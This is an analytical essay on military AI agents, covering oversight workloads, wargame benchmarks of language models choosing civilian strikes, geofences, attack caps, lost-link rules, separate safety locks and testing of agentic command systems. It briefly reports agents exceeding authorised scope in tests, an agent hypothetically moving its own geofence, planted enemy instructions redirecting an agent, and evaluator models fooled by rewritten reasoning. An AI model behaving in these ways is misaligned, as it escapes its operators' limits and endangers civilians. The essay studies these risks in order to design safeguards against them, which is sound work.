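The comparison shows why a signature is not enough. Proposals can still be useful, since the prosecutor would have decided correctly if she had seen the video. An agent that sends pictures of both blue trucks leaves the officer a real choice. Providing that choice is harder with more sources, because nobody can look at everything an agent discarded from hundreds of sensors. People keep control in a system of proposals if they can see the serious alternatives and have time to examine them.

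*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon centre for security studies in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and procedures can serve as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised and not their own decision. It proposes insisting on commanders' personal responsibility rather than prohibiting military AI. That may make some commanders refuse tools they cannot check, but it won't help them find out what the agent left out.

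### One supervisor, 120 requests an hour

Davidovic also answers the objection that people could monitor agents while they work. She thinks the volume of data and decisions makes this impossible without another AI system, which would make interpretations of its own. A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how quickly the problem arises.

Suppose one supervisor oversees 20 vehicles, and each raises six requests an hour, for example to change its route, identify an object or attack. The supervisor then receives 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If a proper review takes three minutes, the supervisor can review only 20 an hour, or one in six. The other 100 must wait, go through without review or pass back to the agent.

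Waiting soon becomes impractical because the queue grows by 100 requests every hour. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that human delays will severely degrade systems that rely on large numbers of machines. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the time available to authorise is "measured in seconds". This pressure gives a commander a strong reason to shorten the reviews.

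To examine everything, the army would need six supervisors working without a break, about one for every three vehicles. That would cancel much of the staff savings that orchestrators are supposed to bring.

It could also reserve the reviews for the requests that matter most. If only one request in 20 concerns the use of force, the supervisor has six to review each hour, which takes a manageable 18 minutes in total. Conventional code can reliably pick out these requests because a strike requires the agent to call a particular tool. But the agent would still handle the other 114 by itself, including the identifications that the six depend on. Live oversight can therefore preserve control over the decision to fire more easily than over the information behind it, which supports Davidovic's concern about data fusion.

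The result also depends on the assumption of three minutes. A supervisor may need only ten seconds to see that a truck has a red cross on it, but much longer to find out whether a building is being used as a school.

### Which targets language models choose

If nobody can check most of an agent's choices, it matters what the agent tends to choose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this in simulated air conflicts between six invented countries. Three language models were tested in 30 simulations each, with one model playing all six countries in each simulation. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets that both civilians and armed forces use, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee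 camp.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on shared targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The menu named each target, so a model that bombed a hospital had not misidentified it. Such choices were rare, however. Six countries each took three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions per simulation. Random selection would have made 42 of these, or about 17 percent, civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose such strikes in only about 1.4 percent of its actions. Still, an army could hardly tolerate an agent that proposes attacking a refugee camp once in a few hundred decisions.

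The models also became more destructive over time. Drinkall assigned each civilian or shared target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a single-question test would miss.

The experiment has serious limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. No human officers played the same game, so it is unknown whether they would have done better. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The benchmark appeared in October 2025, and all three models are now several generations old.

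*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with names and places removed, and checked whether the actions they recommended obeyed humanitarian law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0 percent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 38.5 percent. Compressing one of these to make it faster reduced its rate from 31 to 7.5 percent.

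The models broke the law mostly because they failed to identify a constraint that applied. The small ones often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their protected status. This weakens designs that rely on the agent to ask when in doubt, since an agent that misses a problem won't ask about it. The weakness matters most on the vehicles, where small models may have to act without a link to a larger one. The models on Fury's vehicles are larger than those that did badly here, so they may do better.

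The best result was 92 percent compliance. If an agent with that rate made six strike proposals an hour, each involving one legal constraint, its supervisor would have to catch an unlawful proposal about every two hours. Unlawful proposals could be less frequent in practice, because the researchers chose scenarios that pose legal dilemmas.

Li and colleagues' results should be read with some caution. Three of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also served as judges, although they had to follow checklists written by experts in military law. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so it must be wrong about the dates, the model or both.

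A third test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), measured 21 models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best score, with 95.4 percent correct, but the same model attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a good score on the rules is weak evidence that a model will follow them when it plans an attack.

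### A ban or something less

Davidovic considers a ban on language-model agents for data fusion and battlefield management but rejects it as unrealistic, because companies and armed forces are already building or using them. She leaves open whether such a ban would be right in an ideal world. Her reason is a political prediction, not an argument for the agents. It may be too pessimistic, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades, though a ban on software would be harder to verify.

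An army can also restrict agents without waiting for a treaty. Freestone advises the Australian Army to limit them to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, to keep them from issuing orders or interacting directly with command systems, and to have a person approve any action they take outside their own software. This would rule out anything like the Pentagon's orchestrator. Freestone rated agents' reliability poorly before the latest models were released, but the point about ambiguous orders does not depend on that rating.

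Davidovic's second choice, after a ban, is for governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work. She calls a final human signature in such cases "window dressing" that distracts from better protection. She wants new ways to test agents, including tests with the people who use them, and stronger oversight, possibly by other agents. She also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, based on what that judgement is for. Greater distance may be acceptable if the purpose is safety and the system proves safe, but if the purpose is responsibility, someone has to be close enough to answer for the attack.

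The danger of this proposal is that governments may accept its first part, that human judgement no longer works, and ignore the rest. An army could then drop the requirement for human judgement and keep the agent. The same premises equally support keeping the requirement and giving up the agent wherever it prevents people from judging.

Her least controversial suggestion is that parts of the orchestrator should follow fixed rules that no language model interprets. Such rules could allow only one strike, inside a marked area and before a set time. The agent might still pick the wrong blue truck, but it could not attack a second one or follow the first into a town.

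## Limits on targets, area, time and action

A rule that allows an agent one strike, inside a marked area and before a set time, is an *operational limit*, a bound on what a system may do on a mission. Armed forces already work with such limits. Most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, many stay fixed in one place, and almost all have an operator who can switch them off. The ICRC (2021) built on this practice when it proposed limits for autonomous weapons in general:

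- *Targets:* the weapon attacks only certain types of object.
- *Area, duration and scale:* it operates within a bounded area and time, and makes a limited number of strikes.
- *Situation:* armed forces use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- *Supervision:* a person can watch it, intervene in time and deactivate it.

The ICRC also wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The limits would apply to autonomous weapons that these bans don't cover.

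A year earlier, a study by the ICRC and SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had sorted such measures into controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people interact with it. The study concluded that most situations require all three, because one kind often has to make up for the weakness of another.

All of these limits exist because nobody knows exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike once it is active. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first published in October 2025), the ICRC therefore holds that commanders must judge in advance whether it would be lawful for the weapon to make any of the strikes it might make, anywhere in its area and until it shuts down. Nobody can do this for a weapon that roams a province for a week, but tight limits can reduce the possible strikes to a number that a person can assess.

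### Permitted targets

Engineers limit the targets by giving the weapon a list of classes, such as one model of tank, and a minimum match score, such as 0.95. Onboard software compares what the sensors detect with each class, and the weapon can fire only if an object reaches the minimum score for a listed class. A higher minimum spares more civilian vehicles but also lets more tanks escape.

The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, to prevent attacks on things that civilians also use. Other objects are lawful targets only at certain times. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a target only while it is used that way. A weapon that searches for this type of truck could easily hit a family fleeing in an identical one.

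Even a narrow target list fails if the software misidentifies an object. The ICRC gives the example of a car or bus that triggers a weapon meant for military jeeps. The list can also fail when the software correctly identifies a tank, because the tank may be a burnt-out wreck, its crew may be surrendering, or a school bus may have stopped next to it.

SIPRI suggests adding a no-strike list, which marks protected buildings such as schools and hospitals, and areas where civilians are likely to be. This helps with places whose use stays the same, but not with a warehouse that displaced families moved into the night before.

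### Area and time

A *geofence* is a boundary stored as a list of coordinates. The drone's software checks the drone's position against the boundary many times a second and turns the drone back before it crosses. The fence needs a margin, because a drone that flies at 30 metres a second and takes five seconds to turn may travel another 150 metres.

An armed drone inside the fence can still fire at a truck outside it, so the software also has to estimate the truck's position and block the shot if the truck is outside the fence.

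A geofence is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its position. An enemy can jam satellite signals or broadcast false ones, and a drone that has its position wrong will apply the fence in the wrong place. Drones can also navigate by measuring their own movements, but the errors add up during the flight. A careful design would therefore shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows, and block all attacks once the possible error exceeds the safety margin.

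A *mission timer* is simpler. A clock starts when the weapon is launched or armed, and a circuit cuts the power to the firing mechanism when the time is up. The clock should not depend on satellites, because an enemy can falsify their time signal too.

A time limit reduces the risk that a weapon will act on an outdated judgement. SIPRI points out that the longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians will enter the area or soldiers will surrender. But a time limit does not protect against changes that happen before it expires, such as a civilian bus arriving in the first minute.

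The weapon must also return, land or destroy itself afterwards, and if the mechanism fails, an unexploded munition is left behind. The ICRC adds that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. The commander must still do whatever else is feasible to spare civilians.

### Half an hour or eight hours

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a search matters. All figures in it are illustrative.

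Suppose a drone watches a road junction for one enemy missile truck, and its software mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for that truck. There are 20 civilian vehicles in the area at the start, and another 60 arrive every hour. The drone therefore encounters 50 civilian vehicles in half an hour and 500 in eight hours.

If *n* is the number of civilian vehicles and *p* the error rate, the expected number of false matches is n × p. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent.

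| | Half an hour | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles met | 50 | 500 |
| Expected false matches | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one false match | about 39% | over 99% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. A commander who knew only that it was 99 percent accurate in tests could not tell whether a mistake was unlikely or almost certain, because that depends on how many civilian vehicles the drone encounters.

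If better software cut the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, the eight-hour search would also have a 39 percent chance of a false match. The improvement would only make up for meeting ten times as many vehicles.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. The software may almost always mistake one model of delivery van for the missile truck and rarely make any other error. The danger would then depend on whether anyone nearby drives that van. The error rate may also be higher in combat than in tests, especially if the enemy disguises its vehicles or smoke obscures the camera.

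### A cap on the number of attacks

Suppose the missile truck left before the search began, and the drone can attack several times. Without a cap, it would attack an average of five civilian vehicles in eight hours. A cap of one attack would prevent most of that harm, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would still be over 99 percent, because the cap takes effect only after an attack.

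The cap helps somewhat more if the truck is there, because the drone may use its only attack on the truck before it makes a mistake. If the truck is equally likely to appear at any point in the traffic and the drone always recognises it, the chance of a mistake in the eight-hour search falls to about 80 percent. This is still far too high for a commander who wants to avoid mistakes, not just limit their number.

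Engineers can cap the number of attacks with a counter that blocks the firing circuit once the limit is reached, or by giving each drone a single warhead. Capping a group is harder. Twenty drones with one warhead each can make 20 attacks, and to stay within a shared limit of three, they would have to report every attack to each other by radio. If jamming blocks these reports when one attack remains, several drones may attack. The commander can avoid this problem by arming only three drones before launch, but then the rest can only search.

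The 2025 paper by the ICRC lists the number of engagements among its proposed limits. It also explains how to count them, which is necessary because a single launch can lead to many strikes. It counts each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as one attack, even if the weapon fires several shots.

The ICRC cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which combines a numerical cap with other limits, as a precedent. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs but exempts some designs with fewer than ten. Each bomb in an exempt design must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

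### Places without civilians

If there were no civilian vehicles at the junction, the drone could not mistake one for a target. Limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians is therefore more effective than a cap, and it also prevents strikes on real targets from harming civilians nearby.

This is easy in some places. The ICRC mentions the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, fenced military compounds and air exclusion zones. Armed forces can announce such a zone by radio, enforce it with patrols and watch it by radar. On land they have to rely on barriers, signs and warnings.

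Landmines show that limits on area and time can fail. Soldiers fenced off minefields and put up signs, but according to SIPRI, these measures did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians. States also agreed in 1996 to limit how long some mines stayed active. A year later, most of them concluded that such restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

A drone is easier to recall than a mine, so the comparison isn't exact. But people enter areas made dangerous by either weapon for the same reasons. Warning signs disappear, and some people have no other way to reach their fields or a hospital. Those who stay after a warning are still civilians, and the attacker still has to spare them.

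Of the proposed limits, this one would also restrict armed forces the most. Much of today's fighting takes place in towns, and the limit would keep autonomous weapons out of any town where people still live. The ICRC accepts this consequence because it considers towns the most dangerous place for such weapons. A drone with a small warhead may be less dangerous to civilians than artillery, as a commander whose troops are fighting in a town might argue, but the commander can also use the same drone under remote control.

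### Arming, firing and aborting

Engineers can separate the decision to prepare a weapon from the decision to use it. *Arming* enables the warhead to explode, for instance by removing a mechanical barrier between the detonator and the main charge. *Firing approval* then allows an attack on a particular target. An operator might arm a drone when it reaches the search area and approve an attack only after seeing a picture of the target. If the software makes an error before the drone is armed, the drone may crash, but its warhead should not explode.

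An operator's approval should cover one target for a short time. If the operator approves an attack on a truck and the software loses track of it, the approval should lapse. Otherwise, the drone could attack the next similar-looking truck under the same approval.

An *abort command* ends an attack already under way, but only if it reaches the weapon in time. SIPRI writes that the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can be anything from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a drone is 500 metres from its target and diving at 50 metres a second. If the picture takes one second to reach the operator, the operator takes three seconds to react and the command takes another second to reach the drone, the drone travels 250 metres in that time. The operator therefore cannot stop the attack in response to anything that happens once the drone is within 250 metres of the target.

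Approval and abort fail in opposite ways when a drone loses its radio link. A drone that needs approval does not attack, but one that attacks unless someone aborts will go ahead, because the only person who could have stopped it can no longer reach it.

Even with a working link, people are poor supervisors of machines that seldom require intervention. SIPRI describes three typical problems. Operators may trust the machine too much and stop checking it, especially when they have several machines to watch. They may trust it too little, usually after false alarms, and ignore correct information. SIPRI's example of this is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, after hours with nothing to do, operators may be unable to understand a sudden emergency in time. The commander of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 described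 the job as almost 24 hours of boredom and "one minute of panic".

SIPRI also reports a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a team of robots needs:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

A payload is a camera, weapon or other equipment on a vehicle. For 20 vehicles with one payload each, the formula gives 41 people, including one safety officer. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet. The formula comes from research published in 2010, when robots needed much more help with driving and flying, so 41 is probably too many for today's machines. But even with better autopilots, one person cannot watch movement, equipment and safety at once, which is why the formula assigns them to separate people.

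### When the link fails

In the example, if the operator at the road junction has to approve every match and recognises nine out of ten false ones, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in eight hours falls from over 99 percent to about 39 percent. The workload would be manageable, since the drone would report only about five false matches in that time.

Jamming removes this safeguard. The drone then follows whatever rule its developers or commander set for a lost link, and that rule determines how much autonomy the drone has.

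| Rule for a lost link | What jamming achieves | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Return, land or shut down | It stops the attack | Nobody |
| Circle until contact returns or the timer runs out | It delays the attack and may stop it | A person, if contact returns |
| Continue to a target that a person has approved | It prevents an abort | A person |
| Keep searching and attack any match | It removes the person | The software |

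Under the last rule, a weapon that normally needs a person's approval becomes an autonomous weapon as soon as the enemy jams its link. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise it as having a human in the loop. In the example, the chance of a mistake would rise back above 99 percent if the link failed at the start.

The opposite rule, under which every drone turns back when it loses contact, lets a cheap jammer protect whatever is near it. The ICRC lists the ability to continue an attack without communications among the military reasons for building autonomous weapons. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming will feel strong pressure to choose a more permissive rule.

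Terminal guidance is a compromise between these rules. How much control it leaves to a person depends on how long the drone flies alone. Suppose a jammer blocks all contact within two kilometres of a truck. A drone approaching at 25 metres a second would fly the last 80 seconds without contact. If the operator's approval expires after 30 seconds without contact, the drone has to abandon the attack 1,250 metres short of the target. If the enemy doubles the jammer's range, the army must either give up the attack or let the drone fly alone for 160 seconds, during which a good deal can change around the truck.

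The first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had selected beforehand. It did not forbid a weapon to search for its own targets if officials had approved it as autonomous from the start.

SIPRI advises planners to assume that an enemy will jam the communications link, and so to rely more on other limits, such as narrow target types and a fail-safe mechanism. The ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if nobody can supervise and deactivate them, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. A 1907 agreement similarly required some sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

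Shutting down can cause harm, since a drone that destroys itself over a town may injure the people below. Commanders can reduce this risk by choosing in advance where a drone should go if it loses contact, but the drone needs working navigation to get there.

An army can sometimes avoid the dilemma. The ICRC argues that if an army can feasibly use another weapon that would let a person intervene before the strike, the duty of precautions may require it to do so. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable is one such weapon. Where the cable is long enough and does not catch on trees, using a drone that searches for targets on its own would be hard to justify.

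### Instructions and locks

Developers can write a limit into the instructions that an agent's language model receives, such as "never attack anything outside the marked area", or they can enforce it with separate software or hardware that the agent cannot change.

Written instructions are easy to write and can cover situations that are hard to program, such as "avoid anything that looks like a funeral". But they only make a violation less likely. The model may misinterpret the instruction or give it too little weight after processing hours of reports. It may also follow a contrary instruction that an enemy has planted in an intercepted message, which is the danger Freestone describes.

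With a separate lock, the agent can only request a strike. Another program checks the target's position, the time, the target class, the number of earlier attacks and the operator's approval, and passes the request to the weapon only if all are in order. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes this kind of design for agents in general, with a fixed-rule program that checks each action against the real state of the system before it takes effect, so the guarantee does not depend on the model being right.

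Roboticists rarely trust a learned controller unconditionally in a robot that could hurt someone, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). They have long used a method called *runtime assurance*, which pairs the learned controller with a simpler one whose safety they have verified. The simpler controller takes over when a dangerous state is near. On a drone, it might only be able to climb and fly home.

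The agent must not be able to change its own limits. If the geofence is stored in a mission file that the agent can edit, the agent can move the fence. It might do so just to carry out its orders, for example if the truck it was told to destroy is 50 metres beyond the boundary. A safer design stores the limits on a separate processor and accepts changes only with an operator's digital key.

People can still loosen the limits. The ICRC notes that many remote-controlled weapons can already identify and track targets, and that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them attack on their own. Limits built into hardware are harder to loosen, since a drone with one warhead cannot attack twice even after a software update. However, hardware also prevents sensible changes, and a limit set incorrectly before launch may be impossible to correct in flight.

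Some limits cannot be turned into reliable locks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies which rules a monitor can enforce on agents that send emails or move money, where judgements may be wrong and actions irreversible. Its guarantees hold only relative to fixed judgements or under stated statistical assumptions. Limits on weapons also vary in how reliably they can be enforced. A lock can measure time and count attacks almost perfectly, and measure position fairly well, but a rule such as "no civilians within 100 metres" is only as reliable as the detector that looks for them.

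Developers could use a second AI model to check the first, but *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that this works poorly if both have the same weaknesses. Suppose the agent and the checker each overlook 10 percent of civilians. Only 1 percent will be missed by both if their errors are independent, but this may rise to the full 10 percent if both are built on the same model and fail on the same pictures. A large checking model may also be too slow for a drone in its final dive, so a simple check on the physical action is still needed as a last defence.

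### Robots without weapons

Unarmed robots can also injure people, and developers have published safety rules for robots controlled by language models. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which language models chose tasks for robots in office buildings. The instructions included a "robot constitution" that excluded tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a person with a physical off switch kept every active robot in sight.

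A benchmark published later in 2024 suggests that this caution was justified. SafeAgentBench gave language-model agents dangerous household tasks in a simulation, and the most cautious agent refused only about one in ten. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need evidence of that before removing the off switch.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a separate guardrail called RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. RoboGuard uses a language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings, then checks each plan against them. It does this only before the robot starts, so another safeguard has to stop the robot if someone later steps into its path.

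Other tools work during the mission. AgentSpec, which *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also describes, lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For a supply robot, the trigger might be any command to move, the condition a person within two metres, and the response a full stop. AgentSpec's tests included a robotic arm. A related tool, Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that an agent will break a rule, so that the software can intervene beforehand.

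Armed forces cannot adopt these civilian rules unchanged. A ban on tasks involving humans would prevent a robot from carrying a wounded soldier, one of the tasks the US Army wants its supply vehicles to do. Stopping is a sensible response to danger in an office, but a robot that stops in the open under fire may get the soldier it is carrying killed.

The rules also don't address the main danger of a scout drone, which is that it sends wrong coordinates to the artillery. A useful limit for such systems would apply to the information they send. Each position could include the time of the observation and an estimate of the error, and expire quickly if the target is moving. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 600 metres in one minute, so even if the drone sent the truck's exact position, someone else may be there by then.

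The lost-link rule can be less strict for unarmed machines. A supply robot that continues home without contact could run someone over, but a low speed limit and a sensor that stops it when people are in its way reduce that risk. A scout drone can keep filming without contact, unless a gun automatically fires at the coordinates it reports. In that case the drone is part of an autonomous weapon and needs the same strict rule as an armed drone.

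## How far testing can show that a limit holds

A commander who relies on a geofence or a cap on attacks needs good reason to believe it will work in the field. Engineers set out such reasons in an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. Suppose the claim is that a search drone will never attack outside its marked area, and the evidence is 300 test flights in which it never did. The argument has to explain why flights over a test range, with one version of the software, are evidence of how the drone will behave on next month's mission over a town where the enemy is jamming.

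*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2011), an international standard since replaced by a newer edition, prescribed the parts of an assurance case. It explicitly set no requirements for their quality, so a company could comply with a poor argument.

For Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the main problem with AI agents is how to justify conclusions about their behaviour in service from test results. The results can be accurate and still reveal little about how an agent will behave outside the tests. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network, but how much assurance that gives depends on how strong the reasons are for expecting the results to hold in battle.

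### What 300 clean runs establish

If an orchestrator completes 300 independent test runs without requesting a strike outside the marked area, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its real failure rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely.

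A shortcut gives the same result. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because they have not yet seen it go badly wrong.

A one percent failure rate is high for a weapon. Even after this test, an army could expect up to ten failures in 1,000 missions. To support a rate below 0.1 percent, the testers would need 3,000 runs without a failure, and for a rate below 0.01 percent they would need 30,000. Few armies could afford that many live flights, so most of the runs would have to be simulated, and the assurance case would then also have to show that the simulation resembles a real mission.

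The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. If the testers ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, they would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would rise to about 10 percent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that real agents are partly like this, based on data collected by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, whereas about 60 percent would have been expected if the attempts were independent.

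Even 300 independent runs support the claim only for the configuration the testers used. A new model, a new tool or a different kind of terrain may change the failure rate. An enemy will also look for conditions the testers left out.

### Twenty steps at 99 percent

An agent's mission consists of many steps, such as reading a report, choosing a drone and assigning a route. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. With 100 steps, the chance drops to about 37 percent. For a 20-step mission to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time.

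This estimate is too low if the system can repair its errors. If code caught half of the faulty steps and the agent corrected them, the success rate would rise to 99.5 percent for each step and about 90 percent for the mission. The estimate is too high if one error leads to others, as when the agent confuses two bridges and plans everything else around the wrong one.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to whole tasks, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to complete them. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach a 99 percent success rate only on tasks of less than nine minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, whereas *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that it rises. Zhao shows that the usual data, success rates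 by task length, cannot settle the question because they do not separate changes in risk during a task from differences between tasks. The 82 percent is therefore only a rough guide to why long missions fail, and armies should not treat it as a forecast.

### Eight assumptions behind 240 practices

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

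| Group | What testers assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many | It devises new actions during the mission |
| Specification | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| Specification | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It may gain tools and subagents after certification |
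| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process | Small differences grow from step to step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without a software update |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | It reorders its priorities |
| Composition | Parts behave together as they did separately | It acts on text that another agent has just written |
| Supervision | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It may change or act too fast for the person to follow |

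One of the paper's scenarios shows the difficulty with **specification**. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other is protecting the main attacking force, and the agent would move it an hour before the attack, when that force is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both moves as reassignments and may examine only the harmless one.

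In the **stability** scenario, an agent maintains a picture of everything around a group of warships and hands it over from one watch to the next. Its memory mixes what the sensors detected with what the agent inferred, and the incoming officer cannot tell which is which. After some weeks the agent may behave differently from how it did in testing, but current procedures do not require a new test because nobody has changed the software.

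In the scenario for **composition**, a planning agent, the orchestrator, has three subagents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans may assume different timelines or put the same forces in different places. The fault appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they coordinated their plans, and that check is lost when the orchestrator coordinates them instead.

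Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's harmful requests. When the attacker used the two in combination, the figure was 43 percent. This shows that testing each model separately can miss a danger. It does not show how often a military orchestrator would fail, because the attacker combined the models deliberately.

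Officers supervise the agent that allocates forces by approving or rejecting its proposals. It sends these as fast as the situation changes, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. If they approve nearly everything, the software may be very good or the officers may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want armed forces to count how often operators reject a proposal and to record why.

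The study inferred the weaknesses from documents and did not test any agents. Most of its contributors are affiliated with a programme run by the organisation Arcadia Impact. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Still, events in 2026 support the general concern, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope during tests. Richard and colleagues treat the two companies' disclosures as a sign that testing is still largely ad hoc.

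An agent's design also affects how far it weakens the assumptions. A developer can erase its memory before each mission, fix its list of tools and prevent it from adding subagents. These restrictions would restore several of the conditions that testers rely on, but a naval agent without a memory could not pass on a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. A military may have to choose between an agent it can test well and one that can do more.

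### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They list ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, although many of the methods are new and nobody has validated them for military command.

One claim is that the agent is reliable within a declared mission. Makers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds their software can handle, then test a sample of situations within those bounds. For the drone at the road junction, the claim might cover a half-hour search for one type of truck, by day and in clear weather. If fog arrives, the evidence no longer applies and the drone should stop searching. War is harder to specify than traffic because an enemy will try to create situations outside the declared bounds.

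Another claim is that separate software checks the most dangerous actions before they happen. This approach suits operational limits best. Testers can examine the software separately from the agent, using cases such as a target one metre inside the fence, a target one metre outside it, or an approval that is one second too old. The software follows fixed rules, so the results should hold in the field as long as nobody changes it and its inputs are accurate.

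The 82 percent figure does not apply to the lock. If the agent makes a mistake at step 12 and requests a strike outside the fence, the mission fails but the limit holds. Testing can therefore give much more confidence in a geofence than in the agent it constrains. Testing cannot give the same confidence that the agent will pick the right truck inside the fence, because a commander's goal in ordinary language is too vague to turn into a rule that software can verify.

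Testers can also assess the steps an agent takes to reach its final answer. Suppose an agent finds the right truck but never consults the list of protected buildings. It would pass a test of the result alone, even though the next truck might be parked beside a hospital.

Checking every step an agent takes is a lot of work, so developers often use a language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasons, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 percent. They consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for further review than to certification.

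The paper also claims that testers cannot tell a real change from chance unless they know how much results normally vary between runs. They measure this variation by repeating the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. The paper cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

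For teams of agents, testers can plant known errors and trace how far they spread. Richard and colleagues also discuss reassessing the whole team whenever an agent joins, and buying models from more than one supplier. If 20 vehicles run on the same model, a weakness in it may affect all of them at once.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Some of the evidence can come only from real use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a decision that officials must keep making. After fielding, an army would monitor which tools the agent uses and in what order, whether its memory matches the situation, and whether its priorities still match the commander's. The army would also have to check that a correction reaches every subagent that holds a copy of the mistake.

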